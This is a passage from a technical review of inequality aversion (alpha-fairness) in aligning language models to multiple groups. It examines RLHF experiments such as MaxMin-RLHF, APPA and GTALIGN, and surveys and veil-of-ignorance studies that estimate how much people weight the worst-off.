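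The effect remains if the model can mix the two policies. At α = 0 the best choice is still Z, but at α = 1 it is a mixture with an average of 0.37 and a minimum of 0.134. At α = 20 the average rises to 0.42 and the minimum to 0.139. In 2006, Ao Tang, Jiantao Wang and Steven Low showed a similar result for communication networks, where a fairer alpha-fair allocation can also carry more total traffic.

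Ding and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. When everyone has equal weight, maximizing alpha-fair welfare at a fixed α above 1 also maximizes a lower bound on the average utility of the worst-off fraction. The bound assumes that everyone else has the highest possible utility, so it can rise while the worst-off group's actual utility falls. For example, at α = 2, Y has a higher bound than Z even though its worst-off group has lower utility. The sum of 1/u is 15.3 for Z and 12.3 for Y. If two of the three groups had the maximum utility of 1, they would contribute 2 to each sum, leaving 13.3 for the third group in Z and 10.3 in Y. The lower bounds on that group's utility are therefore 0.075 in Z and 0.097 in Y.

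The only certain results are at the endpoints, where no policy can have a higher average than the one that maximizes the average, or a higher minimum than the maximin policy. This gives a rough check on experiments. If a model trained for another objective gets a higher average than the model trained for the average, the difference probably comes from the training runs, not the welfare function. The check is only rough because the KL penalty also affects training, and researchers usually test on new prompts.

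### Reranking consensus statements

Bakker and colleagues ran an early test with people in 2022, using DeepMind's Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. Groups of four or five participants in the UK wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The model generated 16 candidate consensus statements from these opinions. A reward model then predicted how much each person would agree with each statement, and the statement with the highest power mean of these predictions won. Participants rated the winning statements on a 7-point scale.

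Bakker and colleagues wanted the system to work across the whole range of α. While collecting training data, they drew α from a log-normal distribution, which gives only positive values and occasionally very large ones, and showed participants statements that ranked first at different values, which changed the statements people rated. The language model itself learned to imitate statements with high quality ratings, so its training objective did not include α.

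In a separate human test, they picked statements at α = 0, α = 1 and α = ∞ (the utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian rules) and computed all three kinds of welfare from the participants' ratings. No rule's statements showed the expected advantage on that rule's own measure. The only clear difference was in the opposite direction, with utilitarian picks scoring higher on Rawlsian welfare than Rawlsian picks did. This may be due to chance, because comparing three pairs of rules on three measures gives nine comparisons. If these were independent and the rules were equally good, at least one 95% confidence interval would exclude zero 37% of the time.

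Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three rules give similar results because the utilitarian rule already helps dissenters. Their main tests support this explanation, since utilitarian reranking raised both the average agreement in a group and the lowest.

A simple model shows how large the overlap can be. In it, a person's agreement with a statement has two parts, one that everyone in the group shares, such as how well written the statement is, and one that is personal. If both parts are normally distributed with equal variance, the average and the minimum for five people have a correlation of 0.91 across statements. Picking by the average then improves the minimum about nine tenths as much as picking by the minimum would. The correlation is high mainly because of the shared part, not because the group is small. It is 0.92 for 100 people, but without the shared part it would be 0.67 for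 five people and about 0.23 for 100. Sixteen statements that one model wrote from the same opinions probably differ a good deal in qualities that everyone notices.

Overlap can explain a tie but not a reversal, while errors in the reward model could explain both. The table uses the same model of five people and gives the correlation between each selection score and the group's true minimum. In the rows with noisy predictions, each prediction has an error as large as the personal part of a person's agreement.

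| Score used to pick the statement | Correlation with the true minimum |
|---|---|
| Minimum of accurate predictions | 1.00 |
| Average of accurate predictions | 0.91 |
| Average of noisy predictions | 0.84 |
| Minimum of noisy predictions | at most 0.83 |
| Minimum, when one person's predictions are always the lowest | 0.71 |

With errors this large, the predicted average tracks the true minimum slightly better than the predicted minimum does. Averaging cancels some of the errors, while the predicted minimum tends to come from whichever person the model underestimates most.

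The zero-point problem in the last row arises because the reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person on the same question. These comparisons did not fix one person's scores relative to another's. If an arbitrary constant puts one person's scores below everyone else's, the Rawlsian rule ranks statements by that person's scores alone. Such a constant does not change the utilitarian ranking.

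Reranking itself also had a modest effect. Bakker and colleagues compare the gain from utilitarian reranking to the gain from using their full system instead of a version with 1.4 billion parameters, which the full system beat 59% of the time. Two ways of reranking similar candidates should differ by even less. The null result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training a policy at different values of α, which could produce statements that are not among the 16 samples.

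### Maximin against a pooled reward model

Chakraborty and colleagues tested only the maximin end of the range. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts annotators into clusters and fits a reward model to each cluster. At every training step, it finds the cluster with the lowest utility and updates the policy to increase that cluster's reward.

In their larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators, with different instructions for the two groups in each of three datasets. For comparison, they ran ordinary RLHF with one reward model for both groups and varied the groups' relative sizes. On one dataset, that reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's when the groups were equally large. When one group was ten times larger, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices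 but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

The next table shows how often each trained model beat the original Tulu 2, averaged over the three datasets.

| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled, 1 to 1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

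The fairest comparison is with the 1 to 1 row, because the reward models for MaxMin-RLHF also learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group. In that comparison, the second group's advantage is 4 points instead of 12. The test used 50 prompts per dataset, so if GPT-4 judged each prompt once, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and a 4-point difference over three datasets could easily be noise. The drop in the minority's win rate as its share shrinks is more convincing than this difference.

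MaxMin-RLHF did better than the baseline for both groups, so these results show no trade-off between the average and the minimum. But the baseline fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons instead of maximizing the average of the group rewards, and this discards information before policy training starts. Isolating the effect of α would require a second policy trained on the average of the same group reward models, which the baselines do not include. The results support keeping the groups' rewards separate more than they support maximin. In a later replication, Mukherjee and colleagues also found the method weaker when the minority supplied little data.

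### Four rules for combining countries' rewards

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared different rules for combining the same group rewards in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. In their federated setup, each group keeps its preference data and sends only reward scores to a central server. The server combines the scores by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by using an adaptive combination, and trains the policy on the result.

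The model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, had two tasks based on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys, with each country as a group. In one task it predicted the share of people who chose each answer, and in the other it ranked the answers by popularity. A small network called PluralLLM estimated each country's opinions, and the reward measured how close the model's output came to that estimate.

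The table shows results for the ranking task. Each cell gives the average Borda score across countries, then the worst-off country's score. The Borda score here awards points for each answer in the correct position, with more points for positions near the top.

| Reward used in training | Average rule | Minimum rule | Maximum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau (rank correlation) | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.47 / 0.42 |
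| Borda score | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.45 |
| Exact match | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

In every row, the worst-off country did better when the server used the maximum than when it used the minimum. This is hard to explain by inequality aversion, since the maximum rewards the model for pleasing whichever country already likes the answer most. In the table by Srewa and colleagues, the adaptive rule with Borda rewards gave the worst-off country a score of 0.45, below the 0.47 it got from plain averaging. They report that this rule gave the worst-off country the highest score, 0.61, but 0.61 is the average score in their table.

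Some results for the other task are ambiguous because Srewa and colleagues define two of its rewards as distances. A smaller distance means a better match, so the minimum distance belongs to the best-served country.

The adaptive rule gives more weight to groups whose past rewards were low while a fairness index is below 0.9. Otherwise, the server uses the plain average. The index is the average over questions of 1/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. On three of the six measures in the prediction task, the index was already 0.97 or higher before reinforcement learning began, so with those measures as rewards, the adaptive rule was probably identical to the plain average from the start. The scores fit this explanation. With cosine similarity as the reward, for example, both rules gave an average Kendall score of 0.28 and a worst-group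 score of 0.19.

### APPA and its switch to the average

In their next study, *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) raised the threshold to 0.99. They also added two models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion), and a second dataset. The new dataset consists of US opinion surveys and uses demographic groups instead of countries.

While the fairness index is below 0.99, the reward for a response is

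log((1/N) Σ exp(a_g r_g)),

where N is the number of groups, r_g is group g's reward for the response, and a_g is its weight. The weights add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−h_g/0.1), where h_g is a running average of the group's past rewards. These are the implied group weights of the exponential family at κ = 10, applied to average rewards. With many groups, each product a_g r_g is small, and the whole expression is almost proportional to the weighted sum Σ a_g r_g. The outer log-sum-exp therefore does very little. Because its exponents are positive, it would by itself slightly favor the groups that like a response most, so all of the inequality aversion comes from the weights.

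Once the index reaches 0.99, every group gets equal weight. Srewa and colleagues chose a high threshold to keep the adaptive weights on for most of training, and they argue that using a plain average after that point prevents needless corrections. But an index of 0.99 allows a standard deviation of 10% of the mean, so one group among many can still be badly served. Suppose nine groups get 0.86 on every question and a tenth gets 0.60. The index is 0.991, so the server uses the plain average. Just below the threshold, the tenth group would have had about 13 times the weight of each of the others.

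The switch affected only some tasks. When the models predicted countries' answers, the index ended above 0.999, so training finished with the plain average. In the ranking tasks, the index ended at 0.89 or lower.

The table gives average and worst-group scores for the two larger models. The scores measure the same thing as the training reward in each task.

| Task | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
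|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict shares, countries | Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| Predict shares, countries | Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| Predict shares, US groups | Gemma | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| Predict shares, US groups | Llama | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| Rank answers, countries | Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
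| Rank answers, countries | Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Rank answers, US groups | Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| Rank answers, US groups | Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |

Only four of the eight rows show the expected trade-off, in which the average rule gives the higher average score and the minimum rule gives the higher worst-group score. One reason may be that the server takes the minimum separately for each question, while the reported worst-group score averages over questions before taking the minimum.

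APPA gives the worst-off group a higher score than plain averaging in all eight rows. The largest gain, from 0.359 to 0.461, is the 28% improvement that Srewa and colleagues report. APPA also has the higher average in seven rows. No other rule should achieve a higher average than the rule that maximizes it, so the plain-average runs had probably not found their best policies.

Before reinforcement learning, Gemma's average score for predicting countries' answers was 0.786 and its worst-group score was 0.779. At κ = 10, the adaptive rule therefore gave the worst-off country only 1.07 times the weight of a country with an average score. By the end of training the ratio was still only about 1.2. The rule was thus close to plain averaging throughout, yet it finished 0.022 ahead on average. With the smallest model, Qwen, plain averaging ended at 0.726, slightly below its starting score of 0.730,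 while APPA reached 0.824. Random variation between runs could plausibly explain gaps like these, and repeated runs would help rule it out.

Inequality aversion could make more of a difference for the US groups. Gemma started with an average of 0.835 and a worst-group score of 0.714 on these groups, which gives the worst-off group about 3.4 times the weight. APPA raised the final worst-group score by about 0.02 over plain averaging for both models in the table. With Qwen, the minimum rule had a higher average than APPA on this task (0.823 compared with 0.780).

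### A product of user and model welfare

In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5, a model with 3 billion parameters. One was trained to maximize √(UL), the power mean of the user's welfare U and the model's welfare L at α = 1. The other was trained to maximize their equally weighted sum, which corresponds to α = 0.

Both utilities are weighted scores of the model's output and don't represent the preferences of any group of people. User welfare is 50% answer quality, with the rest for short answers and brief reasoning. Model welfare is 40% answer quality, 20% short answers, and 40% following a prescribed reasoning format, in which the model writes out a table of payoffs for itself and the user before answering. The experiment can therefore show how the product works as a training signal, but not how using it would resolve a conflict between groups.

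The four datasets cover mathematics, article writing, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. The last two columns of the table average the user's and the model's welfare.

| Dataset | User: sum | User: product | Model: sum | Model: product | Average: sum | Average: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.459 | 0.514 |
| Writing | 0.397 | 0.465 | 0.780 | 0.753 | 0.589 | 0.609 |
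| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.708 | 0.736 |
| Harmful requests | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.712 | 0.723 |

User welfare was always the lower of the two, and training on the product raised it on every dataset compared with training on the average, as expected from higher inequality aversion. But training on the product also gave a higher average on every dataset. As with APPA, this suggests that the runs differed in how well they optimized, perhaps because the product gave a more useful training signal.

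Zhu and colleagues report that training on the product improved "social welfare" by 7.2% on average over the best alternative, but they define social welfare as √(UL), the quantity they trained on. They also asked three people to rate answers from 1 to 5. The model trained on the product scored 4.15, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only on example answers. The raters did not score the model trained on the sum, so the ratings don't show whether people prefer the product to the sum.

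### Points on the range

None of these five studies trains a language model at several fixed settings between the average and maximin and reports how satisfied each group is at each setting.

| Study | Rules compared | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | α = 0, 1 and ∞, by reranking | participants' ratings |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | maximin and a pooled reward model | GPT-4, which also played the annotators |
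| Srewa and colleagues, 2025 | average, minimum, maximum, adaptive | the opinion estimates used in training |
| Srewa and colleagues, 2026 | average, minimum, adaptive | the opinion estimates used in training |
| Zhu and colleagues | sum, product, each party alone | the welfare formulas used in training |

Park and colleagues trained at five values of κ but published no welfare scores, and Xiong and Singh tested only α = 0.5 and maximin. Some work from 2026 analyzes the range of inequality aversion mathematically. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies how the best policy for either answering a user or asking for more information changes with inequality aversion. It applies the welfare function to realized outcomes instead of expected ones. The theorems of Ding and colleagues also cover a continuous range, but they are about collecting labels.

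An experiment that uses the same reward for training and final scoring can show how well a welfare function optimizes that reward, but not whether people would be more satisfied. For instance, if PluralLLM is wrong about a country's opinions, a model that learns the same error gets a higher score. Only Bakker and colleagues compared welfare functions using human ratings, but in their setting the choice of function could make little difference.

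A more informative experiment would train on one set of group reward models at values such as α = 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and at maximin. It would repeat each run several times, to separate the effect of α from chance, and ask people from each group to rate the answers. It would also report every group's score, because the average and the minimum can both miss the benefit of a higher α. In the example with policies Y and Z, both fall as α rises from 0 to 1, and the benefit appears only in group 2's score.

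## Choosing the parameter by asking people

Experiments can show only what each value of α does to the groups, but which value is right is an ethical question. A developer who doesn't want to answer it alone can ask the people the model will affect. Economists have asked the public similar questions about income, health and life satisfaction.

Studies that estimate α by asking people use four main kinds of question. In a leaky-bucket question, a richer person loses some money, a poorer person receives part of it, and respondents say whether they approve. Suppose the richer person has twice the poorer person's income, and a respondent would take at most £1.40 from the richer person for each £1 the poorer person gains. The respondent's α is then log 1.4 / log 2 ≈ 0.49.

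Researchers can also ask people to choose between whole distributions for others, such as one society with a higher average income and another with less inequality. In a veil-of-ignorance experiment, people choose a distribution, or a principle for choosing one, before they know their own place in it. The simplest method is to ask people directly how valuable the same gain is at different starting levels.

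### Rating gains in life satisfaction

*What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) used direct ratings in a survey of 2,068 UK adults in August 2025. Respondents first rated their own life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Then, with the value of raising someone from 2 to 3 fixed at 100, they rated from 0 to 100 the value of a one-point gain from each level from 3 to 9.

| Starting level | 2 (fixed) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
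|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median value of a one-point gain | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Under alpha-fairness, a small gain at level u is worth u^(−α), so two ratings are enough to calculate α. Suppose a respondent gives the median answers of 83 at level 3 and 49 at level 9. Then 83/49 = (9/3)^α, and

α = log(83/49) / log(9/3) = 0.48.

Layard and Oparina fitted α to all seven levels and all respondents at once, using median regression to limit the influence of extreme answers. They also got 0.48, with a standard error of 0.013. They take this to mean that the public's welfare function is close to the sum of the square roots of everyone's life satisfaction, and they suggest that governments could use the resulting weights to evaluate policies.

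The small standard error makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Ordinary least squares, which estimates the mean instead of the median, gives 0.62. Including the fixed rating of 100 lowers the median estimate to 0.39. In the three-group example, the best policy changes from A to B at an α of about 0.50. Even if the groups' scores were measures of life satisfaction, the choice between median and mean would therefore determine which policy is best.

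The estimate also varies between groups of respondents:

| Respondents | α |
|---|---|
| Questions made no sense at all to them | −0.10 |
| Questions made complete sense to them | 0.61 |
| Own life satisfaction of 2 or below | 0.53 |
| Own life satisfaction of 10 | 0.14 |
| Aged 18–34 | 0.55 |
| Aged 55 or over | 0.36 |

About a fifth of respondents said the questions made no sense to them. People who struggled tended to give every level the same value, which looks like utilitarianism but may be confusion. Layard and Oparina therefore think that 0.48 may understate how much the public dislikes inequality. The age difference is less certain, because it almost disappears in the mean estimates (0.67 for the youngest group and 0.61 for the oldest).

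### Health and income

Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, got a much higher number. They told respondents that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62. Respondents then chose seven times between two programs. Program A added 7 years for the richest fifth and 3 for the poorest. Program B added 3 years for the richest and, in the first choice, 8 for the poorest. The poorest fifth's gain from program B shrank with each later choice, and the point at which a respondent switched to A revealed their α.

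Suppose that a respondent finds the programs equally good when B gives the poorest fifth 3.5 years. The two outcomes are then 65 and 81 years under A, and 65.5 and 77 years under B, so α solves

65^(1−α) + 81^(1−α) = 65.5^(1−α) + 77^(1−α).

The solution is an α of about 10.95, the median Robson and colleagues report for their 244 respondents. Someone with this α would let the richest fifth lose four years so that the poorest fifth could gain six months. For the exponential family, the median κ is 0.15 per year of health.

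Respondents varied widely around the median. About 51% gave extra weight to the worse-off without ignoring everyone else, as alpha-fairness does. Another 27% would let the poorest fifth miss out on health gains in order to reduce inequality. No value of α can represent this view, because it violates monotonicity. About 4% cared only about the worst-off (maximin), 3% cared only about the total, and 16% favored gains to the rich.

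A similar survey in the United States, *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, reports a median α of 9.1 from 440 respondents, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 9.7. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 studies, finds that aversion differs substantially between studies and is higher when researchers describe the groups by socioeconomic status than when they use neutral labels. Robson and colleagues cite an earlier English estimate of 28.9 from face-to-face interviews, and suggest that people may give more egalitarian answers when an interviewer is present.

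For income, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, asked people to choose between imagined societies and between lotteries. The median relative risk aversion, a number that economists often treat as society's inequality aversion, was between 2 and 3. Most people would also give up some income to live in a more equal society, so dislike of risk was not the only motive.

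| Study | What people compared | Median α | Example of the implied weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layard and Oparina | life satisfaction | 0.48 | a gain at level 3 counts 1.7 times as much as one at level 9 |
| Robson and colleagues | years in full health | 10.95 | a gain at 62 years counts 7 times as much as one at 74 |
| Carlsson and colleagues | income | 2 to 3 | £1 counts 4 to 8 times as much for someone with half the income |

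### Why the numbers do not transfer

A developer can't simply copy one of these values into a training run, and the same is true of the α that Ding and colleagues used for data collection. An α of 10.95 weights gains to the worse-off group 7 times as heavily as gains to the better-off group in the health survey, but about 14 million times as heavily when the groups' utilities are 0.2 and 0.9.

The estimates also depend on where each scale starts. If we counted only years of health beyond 50, the same answers about programs A and B would give an α of about 3.25. If a life satisfaction of 2 marked the zero point of wellbeing, levels 3 and 9 would become 1 and 7, and the ratings of 83 and 49 would give 0.27 instead of 0.48. If the zero point were 10 points below the bottom of the scale, the same ratings would give 1.39. Preference comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward model, so we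 can't tell which of these values would match its scores.

For the exponential family, the same two ratings give κ = log(83/49) / 6 = 0.088 per point, regardless of where the scale starts. However, a developer has no obvious way to convert units of reward into points of life satisfaction.

Another difficulty is that questions about income cannot separate a dislike of unequal wellbeing from a belief that extra money adds less to wellbeing as income rises. Layard and Oparina note that economists usually explain aversion to unequal incomes by the declining value of money, not by a dislike of unequal wellbeing. Suppose one respondent believes that wellbeing rises with the square root of income and has an α of 4 over wellbeing. This person gives an extra £1 a weight proportional to y^(−2.5), where y is the recipient's income. Another respondent cares only about total wellbeing but believes that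 the wellbeing from an extra £1 falls as y^(−2.5). Both would answer every income question identically, and a survey would record an α of 2.5 for each. But a group's reward is meant to measure satisfaction already, so the first respondent would want α = 4 for combining rewards and the second would want α = 0.

Answers to questions about lotteries reflect attitudes to risk as well as to inequality. People who care only about themselves, but dislike risk, will choose an equal society if they don't know what their place in it will be. The effect can be large. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a 2026 study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. If raising someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, then raising someone from 8 to 10 is worth between about 2 and 13 based on the gambles, depending on how the answers are combined, which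 corresponds to an α of roughly 1.8 to 3.3. Based on Layard and Oparina's direct ratings, the same gain is worth more than 50.

In income studies, too, the form of the question can matter as much as the respondent's values. According to Layard and Oparina, leaky-bucket questions usually give an α between 0.1 and 0.5, while choices between imagined societies give values from 1 to over 3, possibly because a leaky-bucket question names a person who loses money and a comparison of societies makes the loss less visible.

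A developer would learn more from a survey about the model's own outputs. Respondents could read answers that a group's reward model scores at 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and say how much more the improvement from 0.2 to 0.3 matters than the one from 0.8 to 0.9. The resulting α would at least fit the reward scale used in training. The developer would have to repeat the survey whenever a new reward model changed that scale, and respondents would still have to judge how much a bad answer matters to a group they may not belong to.

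### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Philosophers have used the veil of ignorance to argue for both ends of the range. John Harsanyi thought people who didn't know their own position would choose the highest average utility, while John Rawls thought they would make the worst-off as well off as possible. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested these predictions by asking groups to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income.

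*Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the full series of experiments with students in the United States, Canada and Poland. Overall, 78% of groups chose to maximize the average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. In most of the experiments, the researchers assigned each participant to an income class at random after the group had decided. In others, participants earned money from a task they knew nothing about when they chose. When participants rated the four main principles before the group discussion, maximizing the lowest income came last on average, whatever the group went on to choose.

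The discussions suggest why. Many participants wanted to protect people from poverty but also to reward work and talent. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compared a floor to fire insurance. People buy insurance to rule out a calamity, without committing themselves to improving the worst outcome no matter what they give up.

Groups agreed more on the principle than on how high the income floor should be. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American sites, close to the experiment's hypothetical poverty level of $10,000. In Poland it was about $19,700.

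No value of α reproduces this rule, because it gives the worst-off person absolute priority below the floor and counts everyone's gains equally above it. In the three-group example, a floor of 0.4, or any other floor above 0.2 and up to 0.45, rules out policy A, whose minimum is 0.2. B then wins because it has a higher average than C. A developer may find it easier to ask people what level of service is unacceptable than what exchange rate they would accept between groups, although the answer still needs a common scale.

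Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, applied the veil of ignorance to AI in five studies with 2,508 participants. An AI assistant helped a group with a harvesting task, and participants chose the principle it should follow. Those who didn't know their position in the group were more likely than those who did to choose a principle that gave priority to the worst-off, and more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. The pattern held both when participants read a description of the task and when they played an immersive game.

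Considerations of fairness explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk, which makes it less likely that participants were simply insuring themselves. But a choice between principles doesn't determine α, because many values of α give priority to the worst-off. The finding also concerns a change in how often people chose principles that favor the worst-off, so it doesn't conflict with the popularity of floors in the earlier experiments. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers said that other AI applications and a wider range of cultures had yet to be tested.

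### Should α be constant at all?

A floor makes concern for the worst-off depend on how badly off they are. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) studies rules whose inequality aversion depends on the overall level of welfare. Its main example is medical triage, where hospitals often treat the sickest patients first in normal times but may prioritize patients who are more likely to survive in a crisis. For example, New York's 2015 guidelines for ventilators in a flu pandemic aimed to save the most lives.

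Governments sometimes do the opposite, as when Indonesia directed scholarships to its poorest students during the 1997 Asian financial crisis. Echenique and colleagues also suggest that a society might prefer two incomes of $50,000 to incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, because the person with $25,000 would be close to poverty. If all four incomes doubled, it might prefer the unequal pair. A constant α can't produce this reversal, because alpha-fairness is scale invariant. It ranks the equal pair higher in both cases at α = 1, and the unequal pair higher in both at α = 0.8.

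Two axioms describe these opposite patterns. If an unequal outcome is better than giving everyone the same utility c, increasing inequality aversion requires it to remain better when all utilities in both outcomes shrink by the same proportion. Decreasing inequality aversion requires it to remain better when they all grow by the same proportion. A rule that satisfies both axioms has constant inequality aversion.

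Simply switching rules at a threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for two patients, whose chances of survival are 10% and 50%, and the ventilator doubles either patient's chance. Giving it to the stronger patient produces the higher average (0.55 instead of 0.35), while giving it to the weaker one produces the higher minimum (0.2 instead of 0.1). Now suppose the hospital maximizes the average in a crisis, defined as welfare below 0.4, and the minimum otherwise. If it assumes a crisis and helps the stronger patient, welfare (the average) is 0.55, so there was no crisis. If it assumes normal times and helps the weaker patient, welfare (the minimum) is 0.2, so there was a crisis.

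Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that determines the rule to equal the level that the rule produces. In the simplest version, for utilities between 0 and 1, welfare v solves

v = (1 − ρ(v)) · average + ρ(v) · minimum,

where ρ(v) is the weight on the minimum and rises from 0 to 1 as v rises. If ρ(v) = v, the solution is

v = average / (1 + average − minimum).

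In the ventilator example, this gives 0.38 for helping the stronger patient and 0.30 for helping the weaker one, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator. The next table applies the formula to the three policies.

| Utilities | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.455 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| Divided by 5 | 0.122 | 0.119 | 0.100 |

Policy B is best at the original utilities. When every utility is divided by five, the weight on the minimum falls and policy A becomes the best.

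In the general version, an adversary picks the group weights, as in the exponential family, but from a limited set and without a penalty. With increasing inequality aversion, this set grows as welfare rises. Echenique and colleagues prove that this form follows from the axiom, monotonicity, continuity and two conditions on mixtures, convexity and mixing invariance. Under convexity, if two outcomes are each better than a given equal outcome, any mixture of them is also better than it. Under mixing invariance, if an unequal outcome is exactly as good as an equal one, any mixture of the two is also exactly as good.

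With decreasing inequality aversion, the adversary's set shrinks as welfare rises. One such rule follows maximin until the worst-off group passes a threshold and then follows the average, much like the floor that most groups chose in the laboratory. The rule is discontinuous, so small errors can change welfare a lot. With a threshold of 0.4, utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.40 give a welfare of 0.40, but raising the last utility to 0.41 raises welfare to 0.74.

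Surveys give mixed evidence on whether inequality aversion rises or falls with wellbeing. Layard and Oparina consider a constant α an adequate fit to their data, but their median ratings give an α of 0.27 between levels 3 and 6 and 0.84 between levels 6 and 9, which suggests that aversion rises with wellbeing. In contrast, *How does exposure to COVID-19 influence health and income inequality aversion?* reports more aversion in 2020 than in 2016. On a scale from 0 to 1, a typical UK respondent's aversion rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for health and from 0.42 to 0.46 for income. This fits the view that people care more about inequality in bad times, although other things also changed between those years.

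A fixed α has practical advantages even if nobody's values follow it exactly. A variable rule requires a whole function ρ, and people who disagree about it have to settle its value at every level of welfare. With reward models, ρ would also depend on both the zero and the unit of the scores, which are arbitrary, and inequality aversion would change during training as the policy improved.

Fixing α gives critics a specific number to challenge. Robson and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone gains 4,000 years of healthy life per 100,000 people, while targeting reminders at the poorest gains 3,850 but reduces inequality. The targeted program is better only if α is above 8. Someone who accepts the survey's median of 10.95 should choose the targeted program, and someone who thinks α should be 5 can point to that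 value as the reason they disagree.

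## Choosing the parameter from past decisions, or planning for a range

A developer who doubts surveys has two other options. One is to try to infer α from similar past decisions, if any exist. The other is to train a few policies that together serve the whole range of α well, instead of committing to one value.

Suppose a product team chose policy B over A and C. If the team was maximizing a power mean with equal weights, its α was between about 0.50 and 11.2, because A ranks first below that range and C ranks first above it. Another decision can narrow the range. If the team also preferred B to a policy with utilities of 0.62, 0.62 and 0.5, its α was between about 0.50 and 3.5, because the two policies tie at about 3.5.

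A choice can be consistent with more than one interval of α. Alpha-fairness ranks policy Z above policy Y when α is below 0.75 or above 10.4, so someone who chose Z over Y could have an α in either interval.

### Learning a welfare function from decisions

Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, turn this reasoning into a machine-learning problem. Their motivating example is a public health official deciding whether to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic. In their model, each option gives each of d individuals a positive utility, and the official maximizes a power mean M of these utilities, in which person i has a fixed weight wᵢ. The exponent p can be any real number, so α can be negative.

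The algorithm can learn p from two kinds of data. In the first, the official states a welfare score for each option. In the second, the data show only which of two options the official preferred. The second is more realistic, because officials usually leave a record of their choices but not of welfare scores. With either kind, the algorithm may also have to learn the weights.

The table shows how the number of examples needed grows with the number of people.

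| Data | Known weights | Unknown weights |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | no growth | d log d |
| Comparisons without errors | log d | d log d |
| Comparisons, each wrong with probability ρ | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| Comparisons with more errors when options are close | no growth | d log d |

The log d in the second row comes from a counting argument. The ranking of two options u and v changes only at values of p where Σᵢ wᵢ(uᵢ^p − vᵢ^p) = 0. This sum has 2d terms, so it has at most 2d − 1 roots. So n comparisons divide the possible values of p into at most about 2dn intervals, and every p within an interval gives the same n answers. Once n is well above log d, only a small fraction of the 2^n possible patterns of answers fit any p, so a good fit is unlikely to be an accident.

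Random errors increase the number of comparisons needed. By the formula, it is 4 times as large if a quarter of the comparisons are wrong, and 25 times as large if 40% are wrong. In the last row, errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with τ · log M as the score, where τ measures how consistent the official is. At α = 2, an official with τ = 1 chooses B over A 59% of the time, and one with τ = 10 chooses B 97% of the time. The algorithm estimates τ along with p.

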